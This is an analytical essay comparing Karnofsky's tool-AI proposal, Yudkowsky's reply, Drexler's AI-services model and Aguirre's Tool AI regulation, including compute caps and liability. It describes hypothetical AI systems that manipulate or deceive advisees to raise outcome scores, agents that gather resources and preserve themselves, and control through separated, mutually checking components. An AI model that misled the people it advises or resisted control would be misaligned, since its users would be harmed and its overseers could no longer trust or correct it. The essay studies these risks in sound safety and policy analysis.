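# Tool AI in "Keep the Future Human", Drexler's AI services, and the debate over tools and agents

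## What separates a tool from an agent: Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2012

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people control and use as an instrument. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers build it instead of autonomous systems that could rival or replace people. His proposal revives a question that Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2012, which is whether a machine can plan at least as well as the best experts while only people act on its plans.

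An agent, in this debate, is a system that chooses actions and carries them out itself to reach a goal. Writers on the subject usually describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the highest number. A chess program that moves its own pieces is a tiny agent, with a utility function of, say, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An oracle only answers questions. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, and Aguirre's includes autonomy. Karnofsky used the term in 2012 for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which leaves open whether the computer would do anything by itself.

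Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-directed, whether the institute deserved their money. In May 2012 Karnofsky answered that it did not, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which began by reconstructing the institute's case. As he reconstructed it, the institute argued that somebody may build AGI within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would probably have a utility function and act to maximise it, and it would be so much more intelligent than people that nobody could stop it. Because the things humans value make up a tiny part of the possible goals, the utility function would conflict with them unless the designers took great care. The institute therefore saw a need for research on "Friendliness", meaning a utility function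 reasonably in harmony with what people want.

Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed, without arguing for it, that an AI would act. Its supporters had referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which includes goals and action in its definition of AI. A 2012 overview by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon mentioned question-answering machines only to warn that these had dangers too. The closest thing to an argument was in Yudkowsky's older essay "Dreams of Friendliness". Yudkowsky wrote that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think: what knowledge to acquire, which of countless possible replies to pick, and how to improve its own code until it is intelligent at all. He argued that good answers are such a small fraction of the possible ones that only a powerful optimising process will find them. Karnofsky found this vague. Plenty of existing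 software searches for good answers, and he saw no reason why a more powerful search would have to act on what it finds.

### Display or execute

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him into taking a particular road.

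From this he drew a general definition. An agent and a tool both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would maximise some quantity P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool only summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and other actions that also score well. For a route planner, P might be minus the travel time, so an agent would steer the car and a tool would draw the route on a map. Karnofsky stressed that no part of the tool's program is an instruction to make P large in the world, and he considered it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something.

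All this assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought they nearly always could. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before acting. In that case, anyone who can write the scoring code can leave out the code that acts. Some paths to AGI would not allow this, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding how it works, but he noted that most of those paths would also rule out a carefully designed utility function.

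Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute had discussed. Such an oracle was usually an agent in a box, with its own utility function, that people kept isolated and hoped to control by force. Another version had a utility function that made it "wish" to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to design as Friendliness. His tool doesn't need a box, because although it may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, he saw no reason to expect it to display deliberately deceptive results.

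He had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to the institute and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre now runs. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a "Google Maps AGI" that Karnofsky had written out as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers could not do at the time.

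Tallinn worried about that prediction function and about what somebody might attach to it. He wrote that anyone could add a trivial "master" program that repeatedly requests the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that requests the packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop was probably easy to add. Someone else could then restore the execution step that a tool's developer had left out. Karnofsky also conceded that his tool would be enormously dangerous with a greedy or malicious owner, who could use it to develop superweapons.

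Tallinn also expected pressure to put it back. If several groups had such systems, each would want its own to spend less time waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed but thought this pressure was irrelevant, because the first reckless owner would probably win before a contest developed. Tallinn ended up giving less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, to a scenario in which the first AGI is a tool, its calculations have no side effects, and nobody uses it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought much of the remaining disagreement was about how people would behave, and rather little was about computer science.

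### Three objections that Karnofsky answered in advance

In his 2012 post, Karnofsky addressed one of the replies he had often heard, that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He doubted both claims. A self-improvement process could run for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of ability, then stop and yield a better tool. Software able to redesign itself in the relevant way would probably already be able to serve as a very powerful tool, so its owners could have most of the benefit without the risk of letting it redesign itself. Tallinn had been less sure that owners would hold back, because software teams are always looking for programming talent and an AGI would provide a great deal of it.

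Another objection was that a system may need to gather data to score its options well, and gathering data is a kind of acting. Karnofsky replied that his tool takes the data D as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to fetch more. If more data would help, the output can include a proposal for collecting it. People could later drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, after experience had shown that the system's proposals were sound. Dropping review this way is sensible engineering, but it is also a fair description of how a tool becomes an agent.

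Another objection was that people might deliberately build agents to get ahead of rival teams in a race for power. Karnofsky did not deny this. He answered that a programmer in that much of a hurry would not stop to apply Friendliness theory either, and that the right response was security to prevent anyone from launching unsafe agents. This works as a criticism of the institute's research, but it is a weaker defence of tools because it allows that the safer design may lose to the faster one unless somebody intervenes.

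### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that telling a machine to make suggestions and do nothing else is "in the end, just more English", and that the hard part is the mathematics that would make a program behave as the English describes. He did not argue that a tool was impossible, and he allowed that it might even be the best design.

Yudkowsky counted four parts of the Google Maps AGI that nobody had explained how to build. It has to work out what the user wants, use a model of the world to predict what each action would cause, find good plans without examining every possible plan, and explain the chosen plan to a person.

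Karnofsky's code went through all possible actions, which not even Google Maps does. A practical route planner skips most of the map, and some of the faster search methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. Finding the best solution is harder still for Rubik's Cube. Anybody can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. In 2012 they still could not compute the shortest solution for each position. On a general problem such as curing a disease, the machine will at best return one good plan out of a vast number. The instruction "Calculate which action would maximise P" therefore doesn't fully determine the plan, which also depends on which plans the machine's search can reach easily.

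Explaining a recommendation is no easier. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning machine might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but the people reading the proposal could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. There would be a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues, but that person would have to take the plan on faith.

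Yudkowsky thought that adding a requirement that people understand the plan would create a new problem, and he borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the report was true. A machine that selects its statements for accuracy can therefore do very well by making self-fulfilling prophecies. If designers reward good outcomes instead, a false statement may be the surest way to bring about the outcome the machine counts as good. If they reward happiness, the highest-scoring advice may be whatever persuades the patient to take drugs.

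Karnofsky's definition contains a partial defence, because the display step in his tool was a fixed procedure that did not select words by their effect on the reader. The example therefore does not apply to Google Maps. The two men still disagreed about whether a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan, and they argued about it in the comments under the reply. Karnofsky sketched a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it by a fixed method, and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means.

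Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what the representations inside them refer to. It therefore has nothing to print that a person could read. He added that explaining a plan requires choosing which of its countless effects to mention. If one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection, a program with no information about what she values has no grounds for mentioning the music. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not "think" as he does either, but still shows him a route he can judge. Yudkowsky also cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected its makers had good ways of finding out.

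Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about ordinary software. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that pretty much all software to date worked as a partner to people, making predictions and suggestions. But computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and stability control, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. Yudkowsky argued that people notice the programs that interact with them and overlook the rest, and that in most cases getting a human opinion is too much trouble or adds too little. These programs are narrow, and people don't fear them. Still, their engineers could have separated calculating from acting and had good reasons not to, which is an early form of the economic case for agents that Gwern Branwen made in 2016.

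### Advice that has no use for manipulation

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) later treated the worry behind the cheapest-cure example more exactly. The report is mainly about Comprehensive AI Services, his model of general intelligence as a collection of bounded services. Drexler began by granting the critics' point that the line between oracle and agent can blur, because an oracle affects the world through the people who follow its advice. He argued that what matters is whether developers optimise the advice for the results it produces or for the results it would produce if the client adopted it. Drexler didn't claim the argument was new, but it is a good one, and a small numerical example shows how it works.

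Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't. The client is 40% likely to accept the plan if it is described frankly, and 90% likely if the description is misleading.

| | Frank description | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the client accepts | 40% | 90% |
| Score by results | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Score by results if adopted | 10 | 10 |

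An adviser gains 5 points by misleading the client if developers optimise it for actual results, but nothing if they optimise it for the results its plan would have if adopted. If V is the value of the plan when followed and p is the probability that the client follows it, the first score is pV and the second is V. Misleading the client raises p, which affects only the first score.

The argument works only if V stays the same when the wording changes, and in practice it might not. Suppose the plan is worth 14 to half the clients and 6 to the other half, which still averages 10. If developers measure results only among the people who took the advice, wording that discourages the second group raises the score to 14. To avoid this, they would have to estimate what the plan does for a given client regardless of who accepts it.

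Conditional scoring does not repair a badly stated goal either. In the cheapest-cure case, it removes the reward for driving the patient to despair with a prediction of death, because a prediction is not a course of action the patient could adopt. But a fatal treatment would still end the disease cheaply if the patient took it. Drexler acknowledged that the outcome here depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He suggested that advisers present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, so that nobody has to reduce a client's preferences to one number.

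Drexler also expected competition to favour manipulative systems unless something counteracted this. If rival developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful, much as news stories written to maximise attention are often false. Developers have a rule for building an honest adviser, but those who want the largest audience may prefer a different one.

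### How Karnofsky's view moved

By the time Drexler wrote, Karnofsky had lost much of his confidence in the distinction. His 2012 post showed that the institute was assuming what it needed to argue for, and that a machine can in principle plan without acting. Yudkowsky showed that presenting a superhuman plan safely is a separate research problem, but he didn't show that it is unsolvable. Both were guessing about which kind of system people would find easier to build.

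In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for explaining why AI experts seemed unconcerned by the institute's warnings. He had supposed that they knew of good counterarguments and had not bothered to make them. Then he got to know some of the experts, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought similar warnings to a wide audience. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he reported that he had not seen any AI or machine learning researcher answer the book with an argument like his own. This made him think the distinction was less important than he had believed.

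He also had a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score for the results. Karnofsky had come to think that with this method an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. This is plausible because such training produces a system that acts, and that system need not contain a list of scored plans that could be displayed. He also now thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its output. In 2012 he had known of both possibilities but thought both were unlikely. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

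## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler began with how people develop AI, whereas Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about what a single, very capable machine would do. AI research and development consists of tasks such as writing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, and automating each one speeds up work on the rest.

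In 2019 this automation had already begun on a small scale. Developers used software to tune the settings of training runs and reinforcement learning to search for better network structures. People still had to define what the software searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. He thought even partial automation could matter a great deal, because researchers could test their ideas much faster.

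The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured a single agent rewriting itself. In Drexler's version, one program might propose a network, another might train it, and engineers would test the result and release it as a finished product. The next round may use a better search program, so the technology as a whole can improve without any program modifying itself.

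An AI system can act without learning. Drexler observed that people call children intelligent for their ability to learn, but experts for what they can already do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, and a trained network can likewise do its job with its settings frozen. Makers of self-driving cars collect experience from the whole fleet, train new software centrally, and test it before sending it out. With 100,000 cars on the road, a situation that a single car meets once in 100,000 hours comes up about once an hour. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete, so Drexler thought self-modification was usually a poor way to improve a product, even apart from its dangers.

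### General ability without a general machine

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His favourite example was translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, since people write about them all, but it still takes in one text and produces another, and then the job is over. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, computation used for anything except the text lowers its score.

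Drexler drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Writers often cite it to show that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler pointed out that such a machine could equally have a small and temporary one. A system with an open-ended goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, but doing so would only slow down a system translating a document.

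A single service, such as translation, is not generally intelligent, but the collection has no fixed list of abilities because it includes the service of developing new services. If a client wanted an engine of a kind that no existing service could design, a development service would work out what the client needs, ask about anything unclear, then build and test a new design service. That new service might in turn call on existing services for materials or airflow. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", is therefore effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

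This settles part of the question by definition. If someone names a job that an AGI could do and CAIS could not, Drexler answers that they have either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. Critics therefore cannot refute him by listing difficult jobs, but they can dispute whether a collection of services would do those jobs as well and as cheaply as one integrated system.

Drexler treated agents as one class of product and did not propose banning them. A self-driving car is an ordinary example, since it acts by itself but has a bounded job. He also did not want a person to approve every step. He thought basic research could run very fast with little human involvement, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it. Applications would need more guidance, which he regarded as part of making something people want.

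Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, made Drexler's model sound less automated than it was. Alexander supposed that human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and that automating every part of AI research would be an unusual project that nobody would choose first. Drexler thought that nearly complete automation followed naturally from taking advanced AI seriously.

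CAIS is mainly a description of where AI development leads, but Drexler also recommended it. He argued that developers would accept safety guidelines more readily if the guidelines matched what they were doing anyway. His argument holds as long as the description is accurate. If agents turn out to be more useful than services, developers who follow the guidelines will have to give up that extra usefulness.

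### Why build an AGI agent?

In Drexler's argument, an AGI agent is a single self-modifying system that pursues goals in the world and develops new abilities inside itself. People had given him two reasons to think such agents were unavoidable. The first was that self-improving AI would turn into one, which he tried to answer with his account of research and development. The second was that an agent would be too valuable to resist. Drexler replied that "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

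Drexler's argument starts from the premise that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Scientific curiosity may lead somebody to build an AGI agent for its own sake, but military and economic competition only create a demand for results. Some owners, however, want a result with no limits, such as making as much money as possible by any means the system can find. This can be called a service, but it is not a bounded one. Drexler thought it possible, or even likely, that people would build such "money-maximizers", and he said that they present particularly difficult problems.

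Drexler then argued that no single service needs every ability, so meeting a general demand for services only requires a way to add abilities as they are needed. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019), an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that complex work divides up so neatly. He gave the example of writing his own post, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on a wide background and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He added that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need those faculties, he argued, it would be more efficient to build them into one system that learns new tasks quickly, and that system would be an ordinary AGI.

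Alexander raised a similar problem about planning a defence against a nuclear attack. There are few past cases to train on, so human planners rely on common sense from thousands of other domains. Alexander reported that Drexler agreed some systems would need broad models of the world and the ability to learn as they go, but said they could still be services rather than agents. This is a very broad use of "service", and Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of a service.

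Drexler's remaining premise was that an AGI agent would not be any simpler. It would need the same machinery for understanding requests and for designing and testing new abilities, and combining that machinery in one system only hides it. If developers keep the parts separate, they can test each one, control what information it gets, and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals. Drexler concluded that the practical incentives for building AGI agents are surprisingly weak.

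Ngo was open to an AGI made of parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify those parts or even understand them. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on the final result, and the system learns the intermediate steps. Ngo wrote that this was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, because people aren't smart enough to design the best internal structures by hand. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, whose points Ngo broadly agreed with, expected structured systems to come first on each task and integrated ones to replace them as data and computing power grew.

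Drexler answered this in his report. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car trained only on road traffic will learn too little about how children behave. It would do better with a model of human behaviour that another system had learned elsewhere. This is a good argument against training a system only on driving, but a much weaker one against training one large network on both roads and playgrounds.

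Ngo summed up his criticism by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Some services may fall in between, strong enough to be worth combining and limited enough to check. Drexler gave reasons to look for this middle range, but he could not show how wide it is.

Alexander was also unsure whether thinking can be separated from acting. People choose where to look, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and a system that makes such choices well may eventually outperform one that doesn't. He thought a service that hands plans to a person would be less effective than an agent, and that this alone would create pressure to build the agent. He noted that Drexler disagreed, and said he did not understand why.

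### When services add up to an agent

A collection of safe services might still be unsafe. Drexler pointed out that several goal-seeking systems do not automatically form one big goal-seeker, since they can compete or check each other's work. Ngo replied that something still has to combine the services. An "overseer" that could do this for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work on one assignment for a very long time. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete with an undivided one.

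Ngo also expected AI to displace people from the process. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The company could then become a single system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

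Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services working together may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also thought that people would probably build an AGI "unless actively prevented", because many dream of doing so and advanced services could help them. His argument about compelling value is therefore about practical incentives, and he did not predict that AGI agents would never exist.

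Drexler hoped that by the time AGI agents arrived, people would have used superhuman services to strengthen their defences and to work on controlling AGI. This requires a period in which the services exist and the agents don't. That period could be very short if somebody asks the first sufficiently advanced services to design an AGI. He expected a delay mainly because services grow out of existing development work, whereas an AGI agent seemed to need conceptual breakthroughs.

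### After large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. GPT-2 was an early large language model, a network trained to continue text, and its successors could soon do many tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. Drexler reviewed his report section by section in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He thought his abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated.

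Developers still trained models before deploying them, and they used existing models to write training data for new ones, so AI was helping to improve AI without any model rewriting itself. Drexler had proposed that AI systems consult a model of what people approve of, and language models could now provide one. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it, which reduced his concern about training agents extensively in human-like environments.

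But he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and now a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler admitted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument about the complexity of general systems. Agents with general abilities might be easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He also said that a language model without goals of its own could still be dangerous, because the right prompt can make it play an agent that plans world conquest. These admissions also weaken his case for a long period of preparation, because AGI may not require the breakthroughs that were expected to delay it.

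Drexler still saw no persuasive argument for a powerful unitary agent over what he called an open agency, an organisation of separate roles. To develop a drug, for example, several models could propose research plans while others look for flaws. People would choose a plan, and more models would carry out bounded parts of it and audit the results. The same general model can fill many of these roles because, as he put it, division of labour does not imply division of competence. This is a reasonable answer to Ngo's point about shared faculties, since developers can build the faculties once and still keep the roles separate.

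In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argued that an agent's plan may be internal and opaque, but an agency has to write its plan out so that other components can act on it, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A commenter replied that unitary systems would probably write out their plans too, and that researchers should also examine what happens inside the model. The reply has merit because a clear plan can still omit a consequence the reader would care about, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of the grandmother's music collection.

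Drexler is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to the *About the Author* page of his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He still holds the services model and has extended it to newer systems. He introduced a June 2025 essay in the newsletter by saying that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of the newsletter, he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". He argues that no one person understands a whole spacecraft, yet human institutions have sent people to the Moon, and that AI systems could fill the roles in such institutions with more stability than people do. He answers the objection that the systems might conspire by saying that developers can give them opposing jobs, train them differently and restrict their communication, so that no single component has to be trustworthy.

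He also writes that today's "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behaviour and do not pursue goals autonomously. This description fits a program that calls several models in a fixed order better than it fits a model that receives a long assignment, chooses the steps and delegates them to other models. The second case is close to the overseer that Ngo worried about in 2019.

In *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, Drexler blames much of the fear of agents on a "creature frame". He argues that people expect any real intelligence to protect itself and resist constraints because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks. In his *Framework* essay, he accepts that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and preserve itself. He thinks such goals come from design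 choices rather than from high capability, but he allows that somebody may still build such a system.

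## Aguirre's Tool AI, and how the three ideas differ

Unlike Drexler, Aguirre wants governments to stop people from building dangerous agents, so he needs a definition that regulators could apply. He bases it on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks and the ability to take on new ones), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, he wrote that only humans combined all three at a high level, which he calls the triple intersection. He uses "full" AGI to mean a system that does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts.

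In an appendix he gives a test for each property. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it performs a wide range of tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best, and a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. By these tests a financial trading bot is autonomous. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is general but neither autonomous nor intelligent, while OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 counts as intelligent.

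### What Aguirre allows

The systems that worry Aguirre least have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can only bid, a small language model is general but not very capable, and AlphaGo plays Go superbly but is narrow and easy to control. Systems with two are more widely useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major efforts. One example would be a machine that answers questions in every field at expert level but takes no actions. He compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, and contrasts them with a pet tiger, which is dangerous in itself.

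Aguirre is less clear about what he forbids. He writes that the gate to full AGI must remain closed, but his appendix on regulation includes a licence for systems in the triple intersection. Their developers would need approval before training and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, before release. They would also have to build in an off-switch that nobody can remove. The appendix prohibits systems outright only if they exceed a cap on computation. The essay's campaign page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, says more simply that nobody should build such systems until somebody can guarantee that they are secure.

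Aguirre also requires Tool AI to be under guaranteed human control, and he sets two conditions for this. People must be closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. Any part that acts autonomously must have a guarantee limiting what it can do, by which he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For example, the maker of a delivery robot might state how often the robot will enter a forbidden area and publish the tests or proof behind that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they publish the average time between failures.

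Aguirre also allows developers to combine tools into a composite system, in which AI models and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. Some components may be opaque neural networks, but none is close to AGI, and only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable. He cites Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services as a detailed version of this idea. He wants developers to keep communication between components in a form that people can read, even if an unreadable form would be more efficient.

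### Caps, liability and safe harbours

Aguirre relies heavily on limiting computation, because the only known way to build powerful general AI takes enormous amounts of it and governments can measure it. He proposes a legal limit on the total computation behind any AI output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. He also proposes a speed limit, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No system trained by March 2025 had used as much computation as the limit on the total would allow. That limit is about 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, and about five million times the computation used to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

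The speed limit restricts some kinds of work much more than others. By Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would let it run at some 30,000 times human speed. But o3 used so much computation on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning that it would have needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep up with a person. The limit would therefore hold it to about human speed on that kind of problem.

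The total includes every computation that could have affected an output, from preparing data and training the model to producing the answer, plus the same computations for any other AI system that contributed. The total for a small model trained on a large model's answers therefore includes the large model's training. Standard estimates cover only a model's own training run, so they can be too low to show whether a recent model exceeds the cap.

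Aguirre wants to build the limits into the specialised chips, nearly all of which come from a handful of companies. A chip could stop working after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renews its licence, or it could connect only to chips on an approved list. He wants the United States and China each to decide not to build superintelligence, and then to set up an international agency to check compliance.

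Lawmakers could change liability sooner than they could set up a new regulator. Under ordinary US rules, an injured person usually has to show somebody was at fault, which is difficult when many companies contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems at the triple intersection, which would make developers responsible for harm even if they were careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the responsible parties would be liable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He hopes companies will then not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

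Ordinary fault-based rules would still apply to systems in a safe harbour. A system qualifies if it is weak, narrow or passive, if its developer can guarantee that it is safe and controllable, or if it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. In most cases the developer would have to submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor, but credible estimates would be enough to show that a system meets the computation threshold. A passive system must be very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest changes.

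Aguirre concedes that modular systems may take more engineering effort than one huge network, but argues that caps would make them the practical choice. Developers who can no longer improve a product by enlarging the network would have to work on specialised parts instead. This is a good argument once developers reach the cap, but a cap set above every existing system would give them no reason to switch at first. Better algorithms would also weaken the argument. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. He acknowledges that a fixed limit would then soon stop being useful, and he would let the international agency lower it.

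His accounting also adds up the training compute of all the modules used to produce an output. Three separately trained models of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP are each below the cap, but an output that draws on all three is above it. Specialists as small as AlphaFold add almost nothing to the total. The cap therefore favours combining one general model with small specialists, or using one general model in several roles, since its training counts only once.

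### The three ideas compared

Aguirre borrows Drexler's design, but he doesn't share Drexler's view of what will keep AI within it.

| | Karnofsky's tool | Drexler's CAIS | Aguirre's Tool AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system acceptable | It shows a person the best action and has no code for carrying it out | It performs a bounded task with limited time and resources | It does not combine all three properties, and people have guaranteed control |
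| Where agency may sit | With the people who read the advice | In services with bounded jobs | In weak or narrow systems whose actions have guaranteed limits |
| What it forbids | Nothing by itself, though Karnofsky wanted security against unsafe agents | Nothing, though Drexler sees little value in AGI agents | The triple intersection without a guarantee, and anything above the caps |
| What enforces it | The developer's choice of design | Practical incentives, testing and voluntary guidelines | Law, liability and controls in the chips |
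| Prediction or prescription | A possible design, offered against the prediction that AGI would be an agent | Mainly a prediction | A prescription |

If companies build general agents, that counts against Drexler's prediction but not against Aguirre's proposal in the same way, because Aguirre expects companies to build them unless governments intervene.

The differences are easier to see in particular systems.

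| | Karnofsky | Drexler | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Tool | Service | Allowed: intelligent only |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Service that acts | Allowed: autonomous but narrow |
| Expert-level chatbot that only answers | Close to a tool | Service | Two properties, or three if it is easy to make autonomous |
| Coding agent that works for hours | Agent | Service, if its assignment is bounded | Unclear, possibly all three properties |

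AlphaFold is an easy case because it predicts a structure and biologists decide what to do with it. A self-driving car steers without human approval, so it fails Karnofsky's test. Aguirre would leave it under the regulation that already applies to cars and add no special liability.

The chatbot meets Karnofsky's requirement that a tool have no code for acting. But his tool displayed its calculation by a fixed procedure, whereas developers train a chatbot's choice of words on people's reactions, which brings back Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. The chatbot is harder to classify under Aguirre's test for autonomy because the test includes the phrase "can easily be made to". If a customer can turn the chatbot into an agent in an afternoon, it is already in the triple intersection, even if it has never taken an action.

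A coding agent edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. A programmer may check the finished code before anyone uses it, which restores a little of Karnofsky's display step. Aguirre's glossary lists advanced coding assistants as Tool AI, along with "competent but narrow and controllable agents". But hours of unsupervised work meet his test for autonomy, and the language model inside the agent may be both general and expert. The developer could hardly claim the safe harbour for narrow systems either, because it covers only systems specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. Whether a coding agent counts as Tool AI therefore depends on whether regulators classify the product or the model inside it. Aguirre tells them to assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, which is a reason to classify the model.

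### How easily a tool becomes an agent

In a footnote to "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on Tool AI, Aguirre admits that it is hard to stay away from the triple intersection, because pushing one property very far tends to raise the others. He gives the example of driving, a narrow-looking task that requires extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. He also says it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

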